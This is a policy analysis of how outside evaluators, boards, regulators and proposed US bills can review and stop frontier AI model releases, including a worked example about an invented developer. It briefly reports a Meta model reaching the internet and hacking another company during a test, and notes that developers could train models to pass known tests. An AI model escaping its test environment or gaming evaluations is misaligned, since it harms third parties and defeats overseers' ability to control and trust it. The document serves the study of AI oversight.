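Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is much more careful about the reviewer's independence. A reviewer's revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also excludes family members, partners and housemates of Anthropic employees. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

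Reviewers may publish their criticisms, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. This right is valuable because an evaluator that can't publish has little influence on a company that has decided to deploy a model. Reviewers also judge whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version of its Risk Report.

Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. A model qualifies as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Both tests concern AI research, so a model could be very good at hacking and never trigger a mandatory review. Anthropic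 decides whether a model qualifies.

Even when a review takes place, the reviewer receives the Risk Report and some time for follow-up questions but has no right to test the model, and nobody has to respond to the reviewer's recommendations. The review may also come too late to influence the decision, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. Anthropic then sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's.

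About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside audit of whether it followed its main procedures. The auditor could discover that an executive skipped a required approval, but would not assess whether the model was safe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that under the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic still relied largely on reporting about itself, because it set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. Anthropic answered that no established organisations were ready to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create such organisations by committing to use them. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review, which partly addresses their criticism but helps only if the Trust uses it.

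### What evaluators can negotiate

Private evaluators work under contracts, so their access varies by project. An evaluator can get a few days with a finished model or several weeks with versions from different stages of training. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Short access makes a finding of no dangerous abilities less convincing, because an evaluator might need weeks to find the prompts or tools that bring one out.

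Confidentiality terms matter as much as time. A developer has good reasons to keep trade secrets and instructions for an attack out of a public report, but a right to approve the whole report also lets it remove embarrassing conclusions. A better contract would let the developer redact specified kinds of information by a short deadline and leave the evaluator free to publish its overall judgement.

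The contract should also specify who is responsible if a test goes wrong. During a cybersecurity test, one of Meta's models reached the internet and hacked another company. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reported that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the outside firm running the test. If each company can assume the other is monitoring a test, neither may notice a problem in time.

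### Government testing institutes

A publicly funded evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but public funding doesn't give it a right to test anything. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the US body, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies and published their findings, but they didn't certify any model as safe.

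When the UK institute lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026, it had no legal power to insist.

The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, so its findings can reach the official who used export controls against two Claude models in June. But the Commerce Secretary has no duty to act when the centre reports a danger, and because the centre no longer publishes its research, the public can't tell whether officials are ignoring its findings.

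By contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to get access to a model for evaluation and to block the model based on the findings. The Commission isn't always required to restrict a model it finds dangerous.

| | Joint Commitment | Anthropic's outside review | Private evaluator's contract | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks and pays?** | The developer | Anthropic picks, with the Trust's approval; it may pay | Usually the developer; some evaluators refuse payment | The government pays; the developer decides whether to take part |
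| **What access?** | Not specified | A nearly complete Risk Report, but not the model | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the agreement allows |
| **Who receives the report?** | A committee of the company's board | Anthropic and the public | The developer, and sometimes the public | The developer and the government |
| **Who must respond?** | The board committee, but only as a voluntary promise | Nobody | Nobody, unless the contract requires it | Nobody |
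| **Who can stop the model?** | Management or the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | The developer | The developer; in the US, possibly the Commerce Department |
| **May the reviewer publish?** | Not specified | Yes, except confidential information | Sometimes only with the developer's approval | The UK institute has published results; the US centre has stopped |

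### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties. A company that breaks it could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A public statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

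The Cato Institute sees this as a way to make a voluntary commitment somewhat enforceable. The FTC would have its best case if a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. A missed deadline for hiring an auditor would be easy to prove, but the agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word.

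A developer that released a model despite a damning audit might not have deceived anyone, particularly if it never claimed that the audit was favourable. The FTC could argue that the board committee broke its promise to get problems fixed. It could also call the release unfair, which doesn't depend on a promise, but it would then have to show that the model caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits didn't outweigh the harm.

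The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can ask a court for an injunction, but more often it obtains an order setting rules for the company's future conduct, and seeks penalties if the company breaks them. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and from 2012 it had to hire an independent assessor every two years.

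The assessments did not work well. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were effective, although Facebook had known since December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order. It also gave itself the power to approve and remove the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what Facebook's management said. The FTC had clear authority behind the audit for years, but the auditor's weak scrutiny left it with little to act on.

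### The FTC's current investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

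The investigation also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse security incidents. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that the agency planned to compel testimony from METR too. A private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from testifying. The FTC can therefore obtain findings that an evaluator isn't allowed to publish, and it has some power to act on them. Developers may respond by sharing less with evaluators or asking them to put less in writing.

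FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the December dates. He helps supervise the accord and leads the agency most able to punish a company for breaking it, but nobody has said how he would use these two roles. The Cato Institute asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, and whether the government might respond to an unfavourable one with export controls instead. Officials haven't answered, so developers can't know what legal consequences an audit will have.

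### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' financial dependence comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat state. The state already required many industrial plants to have an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the regulator. The regulator could close a plant that broke the pollution limits.

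The researchers randomly selected about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new system. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant couldn't offer more money or threaten to hire someone else. Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the audit to measure the pollution again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

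Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

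The regulator had the same legal powers over all the plants, so a clear power to punish had not been enough to produce honest audits. The new payment system made the audits much more accurate, and plants had reason to respond because the regulator could punish them. The study doesn't show that an honest report would have had the same effect without that threat. It also can't separate the effects of random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together.

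In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists tested the effect of doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. Compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections found relatively few extreme polluters, and the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for those, so a plant with a moderate violation was unlikely to be punished severely after another visit. Hiring more AI auditors could have a similarly small effect if developers know which findings they can ignore without serious penalty.

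Frontier AI differs from pollution in ways that would make reform harder. An engineer can measure smoke with standard equipment, but experts disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Gujarat had a pool of auditors large enough to assign at random, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Developers could still pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose among these organisations and pay them from it.

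### Boeing's clear chain of authority

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can fly it. US law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were authorised to act for the FAA, and about 45 FAA staff supervised them.

Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. When a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

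A congressional committee's 2020 report found problems with independence and access in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did delegated work for the FAA perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees owed duties to the regulator but depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. The FAA also couldn't properly assess one change because it hadn't been told about it.

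The FAA also failed to use its power after it had identified the danger. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, once many other countries had done so.

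The FAA had undisputed authority to ground the aircraft, but officials could choose when to use it, and they judged that a reminder was enough for the time being. If Congress gives an agency the power to block AI models, it should therefore require the agency to issue a written decision by a deadline whenever an evaluator reports a serious danger. Officials could still leave a model in use, but they would have to give reasons.

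The MAX is a useful warning about the internal teams in the September accord. They will also consist of employees checking their own company's products, and they won't have a regulator like the FAA overseeing them. The MAX is a single case, though, and most aircraft certified under the same system have flown safely.

### Can a reviewer succeed without a veto?

The main counter-argument is that a reviewer doesn't need the power to stop a model. Bad publicity can embarrass a developer, courts can award damages, insurers can raise premiums, and customers can go elsewhere.

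The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows that an evaluator can influence companies without legal authority over them. The institute, which is funded by car insurers, can't order a recall, but it buys cars, crashes them and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only part of a car's front hits a barrier, and just three of the first 11 luxury models tested earned one of its top two ratings. Carmakers then strengthened many of their designs. The institute didn't need their permission to test a car or publish the result, and buyers could easily choose a safer car.

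An AI evaluator is in a similar position after a model's public launch, when anyone can buy access and test it. Before launch, the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. Once a developer has openly released a model's weights, it can't recall them in response to publicity.

Evidence that publicity prevents harm is more mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak and found no sign that the grades had improved health. Restaurants may have learned to score better without serving safer food. AI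 developers could likewise train models to do well on known tests without making them safer.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to take evaluators' findings seriously. A report warning of the exact danger that later hurt someone would be strong evidence that the company had been careless. OpenAI already faces a class action under a California computer-crime law over the Hugging Face attack. But courts have hardly begun to decide when a developer is liable for what its models do. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from asking for a frank written report.

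Insurers could require an audit before they cover a developer, but in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A developer could also be unable to buy enough insurance for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, in which case its premiums would not reflect the full danger.

Customers have more influence when their contracts give them a remedy. A bank could negotiate the right to see an evaluator's report and to end the contract if the report revealed a serious problem. A cloud company could require a satisfactory report before hosting a model, and would then have a practical way to stop the model from running on its servers.

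These pressures work best when the danger falls on the buyer, as with an unsafe car. A company that uses a powerful model to write software may benefit greatly even if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Reviewers without a veto can improve a developer's conduct and warn the public, but for the most severe dangers, someone with the power to block the model should have to respond to the reviewers' findings.

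### A checklist for judging an arrangement

1. **Who chose the reviewer, and who can drop it?** A reviewer is more independent if someone outside management makes both decisions.
2. **Who pays?** The fee should be fixed in advance and should not depend on the result or on winning more work from the same company.
3. **What could the reviewer examine?** Look for access to the model itself, a version with fewer safeguards, internal logs and the staff who built it. A reviewer who saw only the company's report can't confirm that it is accurate.
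4. **When did the review finish?** It can influence a release only if the decision-makers received it first.
5. **Who received the full report?** At least one recipient should be independent of the managers who want to release the model.
6. **Who must respond, and by when?** Look for a named person or body that has to accept the finding or reject it in writing.
7. **Who can stop the model?** Identify the law, contract or company rule that gives them this power, and check whether it covers internal use as well as release.
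8. **May the reviewer publish?** The developer should be able to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not the conclusion.

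## Worked example: a serious risk found ten days before release

The company in this example, Larkfield, is invented. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation based in California, with revenue of $1.2 billion last year, and it plans to release a new model on Thursday 17 December 2026. Training took more than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 applies. Two cloud hosts hold the weights and run the service. Another company has a licence to deploy Larkfield's models itself through 2032. Larkfield must send it the weights on release day, and the licence doesn't mention safety halts. A third of Larkfield's users are outside the United States.

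On Monday 7 December an outside evaluator sends a report to Larkfield's head of safety. In testing, the model found a previously unknown flaw in software that many water utilities use and wrote a working attack with little human help. The evaluator receives a fixed fee for this job, whatever the result. Its contract lets it report only to Larkfield.

The chief executive wants to launch on time with a new filter that blocks this kind of request. That might be reasonable, because the filter could work well and rival models might already have the same ability. Larkfield's published safety framework requires "adequate" safeguards and leaves the chief executive to judge what is adequate. The board has no safety committee, and Larkfield did not join the voluntary federal review.

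### From the report to the release

**Monday 7 December.** The evaluator has met its obligations once it sends the report, and calling a regulator would breach its contract. Larkfield doesn't have to tell a regulator either, and the finding doesn't start any legal deadline. SB 53's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours apply to incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, not to test results. The EU's duty to notify the Commission depends on how much computing power the training used, and Larkfield sent that notice months ago.

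**Tuesday 8 December.** The head of safety briefs the chief executive, who decides to go ahead. The head of safety can't block the launch but can contact a director or the California attorney general. Under SB 53, a large developer may not punish employees whose job is to assess these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law doesn't give the outside evaluator the same protection.

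**Wednesday 9 December.** The chief executive should tell the board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that a company's officers have a duty to report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board, though the duty has no fixed deadline.

If a director does hear about the finding, the board can act quickly. Delaware law lets directors decide without meeting if they all consent in writing. If one disagrees, they have to meet, and company bylaws commonly require a day or two of notice. A majority can then order the chief executive to stop the release.

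**Friday 11 December.** Suppose the board meets and backs the chief executive. Each cloud host might be able to suspend the copy it runs, but both would have to act to take the service down. The Commerce Department could send an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and the European Commission could impose urgent interim measures for the EU market. But none of them knows about the finding. Under its normal procedure, the Commission would have to give Larkfield at least 10 working days to comment, so even if it had written on 7 December, Larkfield would have had until 21 December.

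**Thursday 17 December.** Larkfield must publish its SB 53 transparency report by the time it launches the model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, although Larkfield can redact details for security. California may therefore first learn of the danger on the day of the public release. Larkfield must also send the licensee its copy that day.

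### Who can stop the model, and how fast

The times below run from when each person or body learns of the finding. The last column covers the case where the licensee already has the weights.

| Actor | Power | Source | Shortest time to a binding stop | Does it reach the licensee's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Object to Larkfield | Its contract | Cannot stop it | No |
| Head of safety | Object, contact a director or tell the authorities | Company role; SB 53 protection | Cannot stop it | No |
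| Chief executive | Halt the launch | Authority delegated by the board | Minutes | No |
| Board | Overrule the chief executive | Delaware law | Hours if all directors consent in writing; otherwise a day or two | No |
| Stockholders | A majority may replace directors; holders of 2% can sue | Delaware law and the charter | Possibly days for a majority; usually longer for a lawsuit | No |
| Each cloud host | Suspend the copy it runs | Hosting contract | Hours, but both hosts must act | Only if the licensee uses that host and its own contract allows suspension |
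| Licensee | Hold back its own service | Its control of that service | Minutes | Yes |
| California attorney general | Ask a court for an injunction | Unfair competition law, untested for this purpose | Days | Only if the court's order covers the licensee |
| Commerce Secretary | Require an export licence | Export rules, disputed for hosted access | Hours | Only with a letter to the licensee |
| European Commission | Keep the model off the EU market | AI Act and its 2026 regulation | No fixed minimum in an emergency | Only with a measure against the licensee |

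The attorney general would have a weak case, because Larkfield promised only adequate safeguards and the chief executive thinks the filter is adequate. The Commerce Secretary could act faster than anyone else outside the company, but the letter would not affect Americans' access unless Larkfield, like Anthropic in June, couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

### Changing one fact at a time

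**The licensee already has the weights.** If Larkfield delivered them in November, its board could cancel Larkfield's own launch, but the licensee could still offer the model as soon as its licence allowed. Larkfield could ask a court for a temporary order, but no clause in the licence would support the request. Sending the licensee the evaluator's report would probably work better. The licensee could be liable for harm caused by its own service, so a written warning would give it a strong reason to wait.

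If the licensee doesn't have the weights, Larkfield can refuse to send them. This would keep the model off the licensee's servers, but Larkfield might owe damages.

**Larkfield plans to publish the weights.** A stop must then take effect before they go online on 17 December. The transparency report would come too late, because Larkfield can publish it along with the weights. An export letter would also come too late, since the export rules generally don't cover published software.

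**Larkfield will use the model only internally.** Without a public launch, Larkfield doesn't have to publish a transparency report. Officials might not hear about the danger until March, if that is when Larkfield's next quarterly summary of internal risks is due. The licensee's rights would depend on whether its licence covers unreleased models. Only Larkfield's management and board are likely to know enough to stop the model in time.

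**The evaluator is allowed to notify a regulator.** The Commerce Department could then learn of the danger on 7 December and send a letter the same day. But this permission speeds up a stop only if the evaluator is willing to report and an official chooses to act.

### The same ten days under two bills

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require the biggest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If Larkfield's evaluator were a licensed verifier and found such a risk on 7 December, it would have to refer the risk by 10 December, a week before the release.

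The Secretary has no deadline for acting on the referral. Suppose the Secretary gives Larkfield the weekend to fix the problem and serves a provisional order on Monday 14 December. The order takes effect at once, seven days after the finding and three days before the launch. It lapses by 28 January unless a final order replaces it.

The order would probably bind a licensee that learned of it and then accepted the weights. A licensee that already had a copy could argue that it was acting on its own, not in concert with Larkfield. If that licensee had trained a frontier model itself, the Secretary could avoid the argument by serving it with a separate order.

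However, Larkfield is too small for the 72-hour rule to apply. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that smaller developers that still count as "large" need only an annual compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework but doesn't have to refer a danger to the Secretary. The bill's separate deadline for reporting safety incidents wouldn't apply either, because a worrying test result doesn't meet the bill's definition of an incident.

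If Larkfield were big enough but the evaluator had no licence, the duty to refer would depend on who hired the evaluator. A verifier's subcontractor has the same duties as the verifier, but an evaluator that Larkfield hired separately does not. The verifier could still ask Larkfield for that evaluator's report.

The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not let the government stop the model before launch, because its shutdown power applies only after an incident outside testing. If the model caused such an incident on 17 December and Larkfield learned of it that day, Larkfield would have until 1 January, 25 days after the evaluator's finding, to report it. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way.

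Larkfield could also argue that the bill doesn't cover a new model. A company qualifies if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the new model has earned nothing. Officials could reply that revenue from Larkfield's older models counts. The bill should explicitly count that revenue, because officials may know least about a new model in its first weeks.

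The table counts days from the evaluator's report on day 0. The release is on day 10.

| Law or bill | When must officials hear? | When could an order take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Law in December 2026 | No duty to report the finding itself; a summary of risk assessments is due by day 10 | Within hours of officials finding out, if an export letter applies |
| FRONTIER Act, with a licensed verifier | By day 3 | Day 7 in this example; sooner if the danger can't wait |
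| FRONTIER Act, for a developer of Larkfield's size | No duty to report the finding itself; a transparency report is due by day 10 | Whenever officials find out and act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By day 25, after an incident on release day | Day 10 at the earliest, and only after an incident |

Publishing the weights would be an even bigger problem under the Kill Switch Act, because Larkfield couldn't keep the required ability to shut the model down once it was running on other people's computers. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the rules on which systems are covered, but leaves open whether a company may publish them.

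The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency a model and its weights at least 21 days before release. Larkfield would have to do so by 26 November, 11 days before the evaluator's report. If it didn't, it would face fines of at least $100,000 a day after launch, though it would have seven days to avoid them by withdrawing the model and submitting it to the agency. The agency's security guidance would be voluntary, so if Larkfield submitted the model and then ignored the guidance, the bill would not make it withdraw the model.

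Congress may still choose a different approach. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models, with federal courts involved in any attempt to block a release. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, either proposal could require someone to act on a finding before release.

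### The cheapest fix

The most harmful gap in Larkfield's case is that the chief executive can withhold the evaluator's report from everyone who could overrule the decision to launch. That includes the board, which could stop the launch within a day or two if it saw the report.

A clause in the evaluator's contract could fix this at almost no cost by requiring the evaluator to send any finding of serious danger to a named independent director within 24 hours of telling management. The contract should define "serious" by a test result, such as a working attack on widely used software, so that management can't argue about whether the clause applies.

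The board should also resolve in advance that no model will be released while such a finding is open, unless the directors vote to release it. The chief executive's authority comes from the board, so this resolution would bind the chief executive without any new law. With both measures in place, the launch would be on hold by Tuesday 8 December, nine days before the planned release. Larkfield could add the rule to its published framework, which would let California seek a penalty if the company broke it.

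The directors will have to spend time on some findings that turn out to be false alarms. The directors may also agree with the chief executive and approve a dangerous launch. Protecting the public from that mistake would require a legal duty to report the finding to someone outside the company. Congress could extend the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule to anyone who evaluates a frontier model, whatever the developer's size. The rule should also give officials a deadline for responding.

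That protection would take much longer to put in place than a contract clause. Under the current bill, the Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one able to take on the work.

Larkfield should also negotiate a clause requiring the licensee to suspend the model whenever Larkfield's board orders a safety halt. This would probably cost more than changing the evaluator's contract, because the licensee would be giving up part of a right it has already paid for. Larkfield will have more bargaining power if it asks before handing over the weights.
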